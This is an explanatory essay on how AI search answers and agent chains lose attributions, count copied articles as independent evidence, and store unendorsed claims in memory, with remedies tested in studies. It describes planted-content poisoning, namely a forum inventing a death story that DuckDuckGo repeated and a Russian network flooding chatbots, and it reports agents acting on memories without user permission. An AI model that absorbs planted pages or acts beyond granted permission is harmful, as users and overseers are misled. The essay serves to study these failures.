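The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's earlier audits of ten leading chatbots, the share of responses repeating false claims rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later, while refusals fell from 31 percent to zero. In 2024 the chatbots answered only 69 percent of the questions, and 26 percent of those answers repeated false claims. About half of the rise therefore came from chatbots answering questions they would once have declined. Correct debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

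Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tried to test AI systems on new claims. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated from its figures.

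Most of the 33 early errors also fit attribution loss or overcounting poorly, because 27 of them concerned pictures or videos, such as a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window that three models accepted as real. A model that misjudges a photograph has misread the evidence itself, not somebody's report of it. But OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the image files. If a model could not see the picture and relied on the text around it, it may have repeated the poster's caption as fact, which would be attribution loss. The published answers don't show which of these happened.

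Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. By then Full Fact's articles were presumably online for Gemini to find. The articles did change the results in Full Fact's own trial, where every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair photograph was right after publication. However, two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

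### One planted page, and many copies

A single false article can make a search answer wrong. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo gave users an answer saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The story started on the Reddit forum r/poisonai, whose members invented a tale in which Vice President JD Vance infected Trump and then died himself. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) says that the forum aims to generate falsehoods for AI models to absorb.

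DuckDuckGo's Search Assist failed by relying on a single page for a death that news outlets around the world would have covered. The WKNA49 article presented the death as news in its own right, so Search Assist had no attribution to lose. It also did not overcount sources in the usual sense. DuckDuckGo says the feature links to one or two sources per answer, and only one of the two here carried the story, though the second link may still have made the answer look better supported.

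The article deserved little weight. Suppose, very generously, that it alone made the odds of Trump's death 99 to 1, and that if he had died, the probability of every major outlet failing to report it for more than two weeks would be one in a million. The outlets' silence would then lower the odds to about 1 in 10,000. A system that had checked any newspaper's front page could have rejected the story.

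DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked," corrected the result and promised updates. The result probably misled few people, because it came from the search "when did trump die of rabies," which hardly anyone would type without having heard the joke. The same weakness would matter more for a minor official or a small company, because readers would not expect other outlets to cover their supposed misdeeds.

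The best candidate for a case of overcounting is a June 2025 story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The freight airline Cargolux denied it, saying its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. But The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had both run the claim. NewsGuard reports that the claim filled search results and that chatbots then stated it as fact. NewsGuard believes chatbots tend to reflect whatever is most widespread online.

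That explanation fits the laboratory results on repetition, but the case does not prove it. NewsGuard itself gives News.com.au a reliability score of 100 out of 100, so a chatbot that relied on just one article there would have made the same mistake. To show overcounting, someone would have to ask the same chatbot the same question with one article available and then with many.

A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 to try to influence chatbots, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The NPR test partly suggests that this approach works, since state-aligned sites appeared more often among the sources of Claude's failed answers than among those of its successful ones. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when doubtful sources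 are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Both findings are consistent with overcounting, but they would also appear if chatbots weighed sources correctly, because questions with few good sources are harder to answer.

### Attributions that survive and still mislead

An answer that attributes every claim can still name the wrong source. In the NPR test, researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had never published such a report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

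An accurate answer would have said that pro-Russian websites claim Le Point reported that the soldiers stayed. Meta AI left out the websites and stated as fact that Le Point had reported it. This is attribution loss applied to a claim about who said something. It is particularly harmful because it makes a claim from sites with no reputation appear to come from a respected magazine.

Meta AI did say, in its sixth paragraph and again at the end, that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count that as a debunk. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer if readers must scroll through repeated disinformation to reach them.

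AI systems can also mistake satire for testimony. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and quoted a lewd joke from it as though it were testimony. The answer included "according to" and "allegedly," so a check for attribution alone would have missed the error, which was treating a comedian's joke as a sincere claim. A record of who says what must also show whether the speaker meant it, which requires the system to recognize what kind of program it is reading.

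The second half of the same answer relied on a Wikipedia page. Gemini said the page described the gesture as part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists and conspiracy theorists. Wikipedia attributed that view to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. Gemini named only Wikipedia, so a reader could not tell whose opinion it was or how many outlets shared it.

The two large sets of examples also contain errors with other causes.

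| The answer | What went wrong | Does it confuse belief or repetition with fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. | It took this from a satirical column. | Yes, it read satire as a report. |
| Perplexity said that "according to 1tv.ge," a Georgian broadcaster's site, Musk did not give a Nazi salute. | The site had no information on the subject. | Yes, it turned silence into a denial. |
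| A Gemini model said that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. | It linked to fake news articles. | Partly, it trusted false pages. |
| Perplexity quoted Birmingham City Council on a strike by refuse workers. | The quotation appears to be invented. | No, there was no report to misread. |
| Copilot said that Francis was the pope, and also gave the date of his death. | It did not update an old fact. | No. |
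| Gemini 3.1 Pro said that real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. | It misjudged a video. | No. |

The answer about 1tv.ge differs from the other examples. Perplexity credited the broadcaster with the conclusion that something had not happened, when the broadcaster had not said whether it had. Even when a source's silence is good evidence that an event did not happen, that conclusion should be attributed to whoever draws it.

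### What a true error rate would require

None of these studies used a random sample of what people ask. The broadcasters chose 30 questions, NPR and NewsGuard chose known falsehoods, and Full Fact chose claims that were already causing trouble. Only the companies have the full record of questions and answers. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* reports that after Google's first AI summaries included advice to put glue on pizza, the company called such answers isolated and said the vast majority were of high quality. That may have been true, but nobody outside Google could check it. Even a 1% error rate would produce a million wrong answers for every hundred million searches.

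A useful sample would contain randomly selected real questions, with private details removed, along with the system's answers and the pages it had read. Reviewers need the pages to distinguish attribution loss from accurate repetition of a false article. If the true rate of attribution loss were 6 percent, reviewers would need about 2,200 answers, fewer than the broadcasters rated, to estimate it to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. An equally precise figure for contested subjects alone would require a separate sample.

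The researchers would then have to decide what to count. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. If such claims were scattered at random, a summary with five claims would contain at least one of them about 45 percent of the time:

1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 0.45

A company could truthfully report that 89 percent of claims were supported, while a critic could truthfully report that nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The most informative measure of attribution loss would be the share of attributed claims in the source pages that the answer repeats without attribution. Claims that the answer omits would not count.

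Published failures are also hard to reuse as tests because companies repair them. After NPR shared failed questions with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. Anyone who repeats those questions now will see improvement, even if the products handle other false stories no better than before. A later test would need questions that the companies had not seen.

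Even a perfect sample of answers would not show how often AI systems count copies of one article as separate evidence, because an answer looks the same whether the system relied on one article or on twenty copies of it. Reviewers would have to find which retrieved pages share an origin, keep one from each group, and run the question again. If the answer became less confident, the system had counted the copies as additional evidence. Companies could do this with their own logs, and outsiders could do it with any product that lets them choose the pages.

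## What happens when agents pass on and remember reports

Someone who doubts a search answer can open its links. In a chain of agents, the next reader is usually another model, and it may have only a sentence that an earlier step wrote. Suppose one agent searches for news about Harnwick and another plans the town's response, saving what it learns to a long-term memory. The wire story might pass through them like this:

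| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| News agency's story | "Residents believe the plant leaked." |
| Search agent's note | "Harnwick residents say plant leaked Monday (wire story)." |
| Message to the planning agent | "Local reports say the Harnwick plant leaked Monday." |
| Long-term memory | "The Harnwick plant leaked on Monday." |
| Plan, a week later | "Because the plant leaked, keep the intake closed and bill the owners for trucked-in water." |

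None of these changes looks like a serious mistake by itself. The search agent changed "believe" to "say" but kept the residents. The message replaced them with "local reports," which sounds like several sources. The planning agent dropped the attribution when it saved the message, and the later plan treated the leak as established. Checking the plan against the memory won't reveal the error, because the two agree. Only a comparison with the original story will, and the memory contains no link to it.

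### How attributions disappear along a chain

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a long chain of this kind with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 fresh copies of the model, telling each one to share the important parts with the next agent. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 handoffs. The city's name always survived, but hedges, quotations and people's claims had half-lives of one to three handoffs.

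Such a chain can make text sound either more or less certain. When Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts that ranged from very tentative to absolutely sure, all drifted toward moderate confidence. In Harnwick, that drift would make the residents' belief sound firmer and the columnist's accusation milder, until a reader could hardly tell them apart. The study used only one model, and an instruction to share "the important parts" encourages a model to cut details. Few real systems have 100 handoffs, but hedges and quotations disappear quickly enough to matter even in a chain of three.

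Part of the problem is that each agent writes its note from the previous note. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents played small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and inherited only a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain of eight. On the ten games with the largest losses, letting each agent consult the full record of earlier rounds while writing a note of the same length recovered 70 percent of the loss for one strong model and 82 percent for another. Asking one of these two models for a list of confirmed, rejected and open points did not help.

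The two strongest models kept a correct fact in their next note nearly nine times in ten, but added a missing fact only about one time in seven. Attributions are probably even harder to recover, because a player can rediscover a rule by playing another round, while an agent that has only "the plant leaked" cannot work out who said so. The planning agent should therefore write its memory from the wire story, or at least keep a link to it.

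AI systems can give a claim too much authority when they save it to memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated something directly, such as living in Seattle. In the other, the same claim came from a source that could not speak for the user, such as a third party's report. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least some of the claims the user hadn't endorsed with more authority than their source allowed. The other combination stored none of these claims at all. Overall, the systems left out 74 percent of them, stored 17.8 percent with too much authority and stored 8.2 percent properly, so more than two-thirds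 of those stored had lost a qualification that mattered.

Research agents, which search the web and write reports, seem to build on their own unsupported claims less often than these results might suggest. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited the visible steps of six such agents, five commercial and one open-source, on 100 questions chosen for difficulty. In the five agents with planning data, only 0.2 to 1.8 percent of planned steps relied on an earlier claim that the evidence did not support. Citing the wrong document was much more common. Depending on the agent, 7 to 21 percent of claims were supported by the retrieved material but not by the documents cited for them. A later step that relied on those citations would use the wrong source.

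### A teammate's word and a test log

Software agents face the same problem when they share work. Suppose one agent edits a program and tells another, "The tests pass." The second agent saves "Tests pass," and a third releases the program, relying on that note. The first agent may have run all the tests, run half of them, or assumed that such a small edit could not break anything. A test log is better evidence than the agent's report because its contents depend on what happened when the tests ran.

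Suppose the teammate would say "the tests pass" with probability 0.95 if they do and 0.3 if they don't, while a log would show a pass with probability 0.99 if they do and 0.01 if they don't. If passing and failing start out equally likely, the teammate's message alone raises the probability that the tests pass to 76 percent, and the log alone raises it to 99 percent. Three more agents repeating the teammate's message would leave the 76 percent unchanged.

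A log can also mislead if someone changed the code after the tests ran, so the memory should include the command, the code version and the time as well as the result. *HalluWorld* (2026) used records like these to test models on software sessions. Its software saved each command, the folder where it ran, the output and copies of relevant files, so that the record contained the answer to every question.

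An agent with access to the record may not use it. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an agent had to decide who was responsible for a failure that crossed company boundaries. It had the relevant observations and a suggestion from an agent earlier in the chain. It was right 4.1 percent of the time, against a baseline of 20 percent. Deleting the suggestion but keeping the observations raised its accuracy by 41.2 points. The agent had been relaying the suggestion when its job was to check it. A teammate's word is still evidence, though, and deleting the suggestion where it was correct lowered accuracy by 14.7 points.

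### What a belief predicts and what it is worth

An agent may also store an estimate, such as "residents' complaints about the plant turn out to be right half the time." That estimate could come from one correct complaint out of two or from 20 out of 40. If the agent started with no view about the rate, the next correct complaint should raise the estimate to 60 percent in the first case and to about 51 percent in the second.

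Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call what a belief predicts now its content, and the number of new observations that prediction is worth its weight. To measure weight, they gave models evidence about a coin, added the same new tosses and asked for an estimate. They varied the share of heads in the old evidence and in the new, and calculated:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses. The slope a is how much the final estimate changes for a given change in the old share of heads, and S is how much it changes for the same change in the new share. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, raising the old share from 25 to 75 percent raises the final estimate by 39 points. Raising the new share by the same amount raises the estimate a quarter as much, so w = 16 × 4 = 64. The old evidence counts as exactly 64 tosses, the number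 the reasoner had seen, and this would also be true if the reasoner had only read the totals.

Nine downloadable models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, did not behave this way. When they saw all 64 tosses, the tosses were worth 20 to 53 new ones. When they read a summary of the number of heads and tails, the same tosses were worth 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. In the largest model, a summary was worth 9 tosses when the question was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and 25 when it was about the next toss.

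The problem largely disappeared when three of the models reasoned before answering. They wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether the models were given a summary or the full record, although any miscount carried through to the answer. Among closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon weighted both the summary and the full record at about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record.

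A developer who replaces a long history with a summary may therefore get the same answer at first but a different one after the next piece of evidence. Since some models give summaries too much weight and others too little, no single correction would work for all of them. A memory should include the counts behind an estimate, and the model should calculate with them.

A rate that a source states without saying how many observations it rests on is harder still to weigh. Li and colleagues told models that a source put the probability of heads at some figure, and that the source had been accurate 95 or 55 percent of the time. A sensible reasoner would discount the figure according to that record and drop it if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models examined most closely, only Qwen3-32B did both. When asked about the next hundred tosses, Llama-3.1-8B kept the stated rate even after 16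 new tosses. The other five revised it, but gave it as much weight as anywhere from 11 to 288 tosses. If an agent's memory holds only "a consultant puts the leak rate at 5 percent a year," how far new evidence shifts that estimate depends heavily on which model reads it.

Coin tosses differ greatly from news reports because each toss is independent and carries the same amount of information, whereas ten articles may rest on one interview. Li and colleagues also put all the evidence in the prompt and did not test a separate memory store.

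For a single event such as Monday's leak, an agent needs only the current odds to update on new independent evidence. If it remembers a 31 percent chance of a leak, the inspector's finding should lower that to 8 percent, whatever evidence produced the 31. But the agent also needs to know whether a new report is independent of the old ones. Suppose the 31 percent came from the wire story, but the memory contains only the number. The next day the agent finds a reprint, applies the likelihood ratio of 4 again and gets 64 percent. Another reprint raises it to 88 percent. If the memory had included a note that the estimate relied on the news agency's interviews, the agent could have stayed at 31 percent.

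### Which sources agents follow

Keeping a source's name also affects how much a model trusts the claim. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) asked 12 models to compare pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favored certain outlets. In a test with real coverage of 3,855 news events, swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked.

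Preferring certain sources can be reasonable, since an outlet's record is evidence about its stories. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health and 19 percent for papers on computer vision. Other preferences could not reflect an outlet's record, because they changed with how the prompt described the same outlet. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53 percent under its handle on X. Models also judged an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since.

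These preferences can lead agents to choose a worse option. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), 12 agent models searched for items such as products and hotels. When the item from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than the item from a disfavored site, the agents still chose it about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when it came from the disfavored site.

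It is therefore important for an agent's memory to record who made the claim. If a respected newspaper quotes Harnwick residents who guess that there was a leak, and the agent saves "leak, according to the paper," a later step may trust the guess because of the newspaper's reputation.

Research agents also give too much weight to poor sources that answer the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 questions whose answers an agent must piece together from business records. For one question, the agent must identify the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records point to Brindle Components. The researchers then added one false document, which for this question was a short trade review that named another company. Among four models that did well without such documents, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. In *Is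 Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from zero to 54.7 percent.

The type of source made some difference in DRNoise. On questions it had answered correctly before, GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer 84.0 percent of the time from a trade review, 82.7 percent from an official audit report and 54.3 percent from a hedged, anonymous forum post. It was right to trust the forum post less, but it still chose the post's answer over the records more than half the time. GPT-5.4 also searched less once the false document was available, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly despite the false document, so much of the failure came from ending the search too soon.

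### True posts and conclusions nobody reported

An agent can also save a claim that none of its sources made. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six news events. Each agent read a feed of truthful posts, wrote down its interpretation and then judged whether the feed supported a rumor. No single post established any of the rumors, yet 12 of the 14 models accepted more than 65 percent of them.

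Posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* reported that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was there when it began and that he later died. An agent concluded that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of deaths. In a feed about the Sydney café siege, an agent took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages.

The researchers chose the posts to mislead, so these rates do not show how often agents make mistakes with ordinary feeds. Some of the rumors may have been true, but the agents were still wrong to treat a possible connection as one the posts had established.

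Adding more agents did not help much. When five agents read the same feed and voted, the majority accepted 59.6 to 75.0 percent of the rumors, depending on the group of models. Another model, given both the feed and the five agents' reports, accepted 57.7 to 69.5 percent. Because the agents all interpreted the same feed, their reports were not independent, and their agreement may show only that the feed misled them all in the same way. If such an agent saves "Merabet was the first victim," the memory should mark the claim as the agent's own inference, since there is no source to name.

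A report can influence later agents even when they don't repeat its claims. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), social media comments changed the view of an agent that read them, and part of that change passed to later agents. The agents almost never restated the comments' claims, so recording each claim's source would not have revealed the effect.

### Whether stored provenance changes decisions

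Developers have begun to build memories that keep provenance, the record of where information came from and who passed it on. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), each memory should include its source, author, supporting evidence and confidence, and how the system transformed the original material. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) stores sourced facts separately from the agent's inferences, and lists a rival system as keeping no provenance after it rewrites its log. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that a system can always recover the recorded sources if it archives its observations and links its memories to them properly. The proof does not guarantee that the memories are true.

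Better scores on memory tests are only indirect evidence that an agent uses provenance. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory design that separates raw evidence, search cues and supported claims. This design scored 48.3 on a test of long conversations, compared with 40.7 for the next-best system. But it also changes how the agent finds and organizes memories, which could explain the gain.

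A direct test keeps the claim and the later task the same and changes only the stored source. Zhan, Guo and colleagues ran this kind of test on permission to act. Each agent received a memory and a request that depended on it, such as updating a user's profile. The agent was supposed to act if the user had supplied the information, but not if the information came from a source that could not speak for the user.

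| What the memory contained | Acted without permission | Acted correctly with permission |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made agents act about half as often in both situations, so it made them more cautious but no better at telling good sources from bad. Naming the source in words helped a little with that, and an explicit label helped far more. However, Zhan, Guo and colleagues measured permission, and following a label that forbids an action is simpler than judging how reliable a source is.

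The same design could test decisions about what is true. Suppose an agent has a remembered claim that the Harnwick plant leaked and must decide whether to close the intake, using the water manager's 20 percent threshold. In one version, the claim comes from an unfamiliar website that did its own reporting. The earlier figures then put the probability of a leak at 16 percent, so the agent should leave the intake open. In the other version, the agent should close it because the claim comes from the news agency's interviews, which raise the probability to 31 percent.

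The agent then reads a reprint of those interviews. The reprint should raise the probability to about 43 percent if the agent's memory came from the website, because the interviews are then new evidence, but the probability should stay at 31 percent if the memory came from the interviews. An agent that ignored the stored source would give the same answers in both versions, and one that became cautious whenever it saw a source would change its mind in both or in neither.

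## Whether instructions, filtering or training can fix the problem

A provenance label helps only if the model weighs sources sensibly, and repetition bias makes that harder. A developer can try to correct the bias by instructing the model, changing which reports it reads, or training it to respond differently.

### Asking the model to ignore repetition

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence or two to the prompt. Schuster and colleagues tried this on the 13 models that had switched answers when a social media account posted the same table twice. They told each model to identify which sources supported each answer and to assess how credible those sources were before deciding. They also added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

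The instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the preferences the models had shown without repetition. Only Llama 3.1 70B consistently returned to them. In the Qwen models, the instruction reduced the influence of one account posting twice more than that of two accounts agreeing, which is appropriate because agreement between two accounts is stronger evidence. Removing the sentence about repetition but keeping the request to assess credibility worked almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from drawing the model's attention to who is speaking.

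The drawback is that the instruction also made models rely more heavily on government sources. Nobody knew which birth date in these tables was right, so the shift made the models more consistent but can't be counted as a gain in accuracy. A model that has learned to rely on the registry will do so even when the registry entry contains a typing error.

The instruction not to check facts was much more helpful to models that had misread questions about a user's beliefs, but a model that gives weight to every extra copy may not have such a simple misunderstanding to correct.

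### What developers' published rules ask for

Companies also write general rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to use good judgment about search results, documents and tool output, "showing appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites." The same rule covers reports from Claude's subagents (copies of the model working under its direction), so Claude should evaluate a subagent's message that the tests pass. Anthropic adds that it may issue separate guidance on how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability."

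Anthropic wants Claude to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has" and to base its confidence on the evidence, even when that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies." Anthropic also counts technically true statements that create a false impression as deception. That would include attributing a settled fact to "historians", which suggests that somebody doubts it.

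Skepticism about bad websites would help a system that finds a leak story on an unknown site, but not much when ten respectable papers have all reprinted one agency story, because all ten sites are reliable. The rule on confidence does apply, since ten reprints don't justify near certainty, but the model has to infer that itself.

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic describes the constitution as a crucial part of training but concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals." No published experiment appears to isolate how these passages affect the way a model handles repeated reports.

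OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a Chain of Command for "deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation." It ranks OpenAI, the developers who build on its models, and users to settle conflicts between their instructions. This ranking doesn't help the model decide between two newspapers that disagree about a leak, because neither newspaper is giving it instructions.

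*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in the Spec's second version, and "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors as user-level rules, which are stronger. Because guidelines are defaults that are easier to override, a developer who asks for short, confident answers may get fewer hedges. OpenAI may have changed the ranking since.

### Showing the model one report per group of copies

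A note that the reports are copies has little effect on some models, such as phi4, so Metales and colleagues changed the evidence instead of the model.

The software breaks the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words and compares articles from different outlets. It links two articles if they share at least about 60 percent of their combined runs, and linked articles form a group. A judging model then sees only the earliest article from each group.

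The researchers tested this on a continual learner, a model that keeps training on new claims as they arrive. Each simulated world contained 500 true claims and 171 lies. In the version with copied lies, every lie had one original report and ten verbatim copies. An LLM judge read the reports as they came in over 30 simulated days and decided which claims the learner would train on. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted, averaged over three runs.

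| Judge | Copied lies, all reports shown | Copied lies, one per group | True claims, all reports shown | True claims, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Grouping reduced the share of copied lies that judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points. The largest drop in accepted true claims was 4.2 points, for Llama 3.2. The share of lies about invented people that the learner absorbed fell from 83 to 51 percent with phi4 as judge, but only from 88 to 87 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because Flash already tends to accept a single report.

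A simpler system would do without the judge and accept any claim that appears in two separate groups. That is the journalist's two-source rule turned into code, and it fails because the software sometimes misses a copy. In the simulation it caught each verbatim copy 92 percent of the time. A single missed copy looks like a second source, and the chance of missing at least one in ten is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

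The two-group rule accepted 57 percent of copied lies and only half of the true claims, since the other half had a single source. Someone who sent out twenty copies of a lie would raise the acceptance rate for copied lies to about 81 percent, so the rule rewards the copying it is meant to prevent. Requiring three reports without grouping them was worse, accepting every copied lie and a quarter of the true claims.

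### Catching copies in new words

Software that links articles by comparing runs of words fails when someone rewords the article. Phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded 200 articles, and the software linked none of the new versions to the originals.

Metales and colleagues got much further by looking at names and figures. A rewrite usually keeps the people, places, dates and amounts of the original, while a reporter who has done separate work tends to bring new ones. For a later report that resembles an earlier one, they calculate:

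novelty = items in the later report that the earlier one lacks / all items in the later report

An item is a name, a date, a quantity or a quotation, though the quotations turned out to add nothing. The novelty score is the share of items in the later report that are new, and a score below 0.4 marks that report as a copy. Suppose a website rewords the Harnwick wire story, and one of the five items in its version is new. Its score is 0.2, so it is grouped with the wire story. A reporter who phoned the county inspector might write an article with ten items, six of them new, and its score of 0.6 would keep it separate.

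The test caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, 81 percent of Llama's and 90 percent of Gemini's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When the researchers asked phi4 to add a few invented details, the test caught only 74 percent of its rewrites.

The test did badly on ordinary journalism, recognizing 17 percent of 63 pairs of articles that people had written from the same source, such as a press release. Journalists add names and figures of their own even when the substance comes from a press office. The test is therefore good at detecting when a machine has reworded one article to look like independent reporting, but poor at detecting churnalism, the newsroom term for journalists reworking press releases.

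A filter that matches names and dates also ignores what a report asserts. Metales and colleagues point out that "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names. If the plant's owners issued a denial that repeated the names and dates in the wire story, the filter could treat it as a copy and show the judge only the accusation.

For a more realistic test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57 to 9 percent. For reworded lies it fell from 67 to 14 percent, and for reworded lies with invented details from 67 to 34 percent. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

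The 9 percent figure makes the software look better than it is, because the copied articles came from groups that the same software had found. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem, and they are better than the simulation had suggested, partly because misses tend to fall in the same sets. In a separate check on 20 sets of ten rewrites, the software missed at least one rewrite in 15 percent of the sets, compared with the 46 percent expected if misses were independent.

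Llama 3.2 also accepted far fewer lies in this trial, but its acceptance of true claims dropped by 10 points, from 34 to 24 percent, because repetition had been leading it to accept true claims as well as false ones. Acceptance of true claims can therefore fall further with real news than the 4.2 points found in the simulation.

This approach fails when sources coordinate. Suppose two websites agree to report that the plant's manager fled the country, and each writes its own story with its own invented witnesses. There is no copied text to match. Phi4 accepted 62 percent of such lies with every report shown and 61 percent after filtering, and the rule requiring two groups accepted 99 percent. Most of the useful clues are outside the wording, and Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns the sites, when each story appeared, and whether the stories share a mistake.

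### Weighting sources by their record

Once a system has dealt with copies, it still has to choose between sources that disagree. Hwang and colleagues replaced the one-source-one-vote rule with a weighted vote:

chosen answer = the answer u with the largest Σᵢ vᵢ × 1(yᵢ = u)

This is the majority formula with a weight, vᵢ, for each source. The system estimates the weights without any human fact-checking:

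1. It gives every source a weight of 1 and puts a set of test questions to each source's documents.
2. It takes the weighted vote on each question as the provisional answer.
3. It scores each source by how often it matches that answer, ignoring questions on which the source has nothing to offer.
4. It turns the score w into a new weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and returns to the second step until the weights settle.

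In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Three of the six sources had no information on this, two gave November 2018, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would have picked the wrong year. The system had scored the two incorrect sources at 0.26 and 0.32, which gave them weights of 0.56 and 0.92. It had scored the correct source at 0.89, which gave it a weight of 4.34, more than the other two combined.

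The scores can come close to those of human fact-checkers. Using news searches, the system estimated that 17.5 percent of one politician's checked claims were true, compared with the fact-checkers' 16.5 percent. For a breaking-news account on X, it estimated 66 percent, compared with 74 percent. Hwang and colleagues expect it to do worse on specialized topics, where it has little to compare a claim with. It would also be slow to detect that someone had hacked a reliable account.

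Running a model on every source takes 1,000 calls per question if there are 1,000 sources. Starting with the most reliable sources and stopping after finding four with relevant information cut this to fewer than nine calls, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

However, the formula does not account for copying. If ten newspapers reprint one agency story, each adds its full weight to the total.

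### Telling the model about the outlet

A system can also use existing human ratings of news sources. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 fact-checked claims for which Google's top results disagreed. They tested using descriptions of the outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, at three stages. The table shows how many percentage points each use added to a model's accuracy, compared with the same model answering directly without the ratings.

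| Use of the rating | Llama 3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove documents from low-rated outlets | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Add a credibility score when ranking passages | −3.6 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| Put the outlet's description next to each passage | +1.8 | +0.8 | +2.3 |

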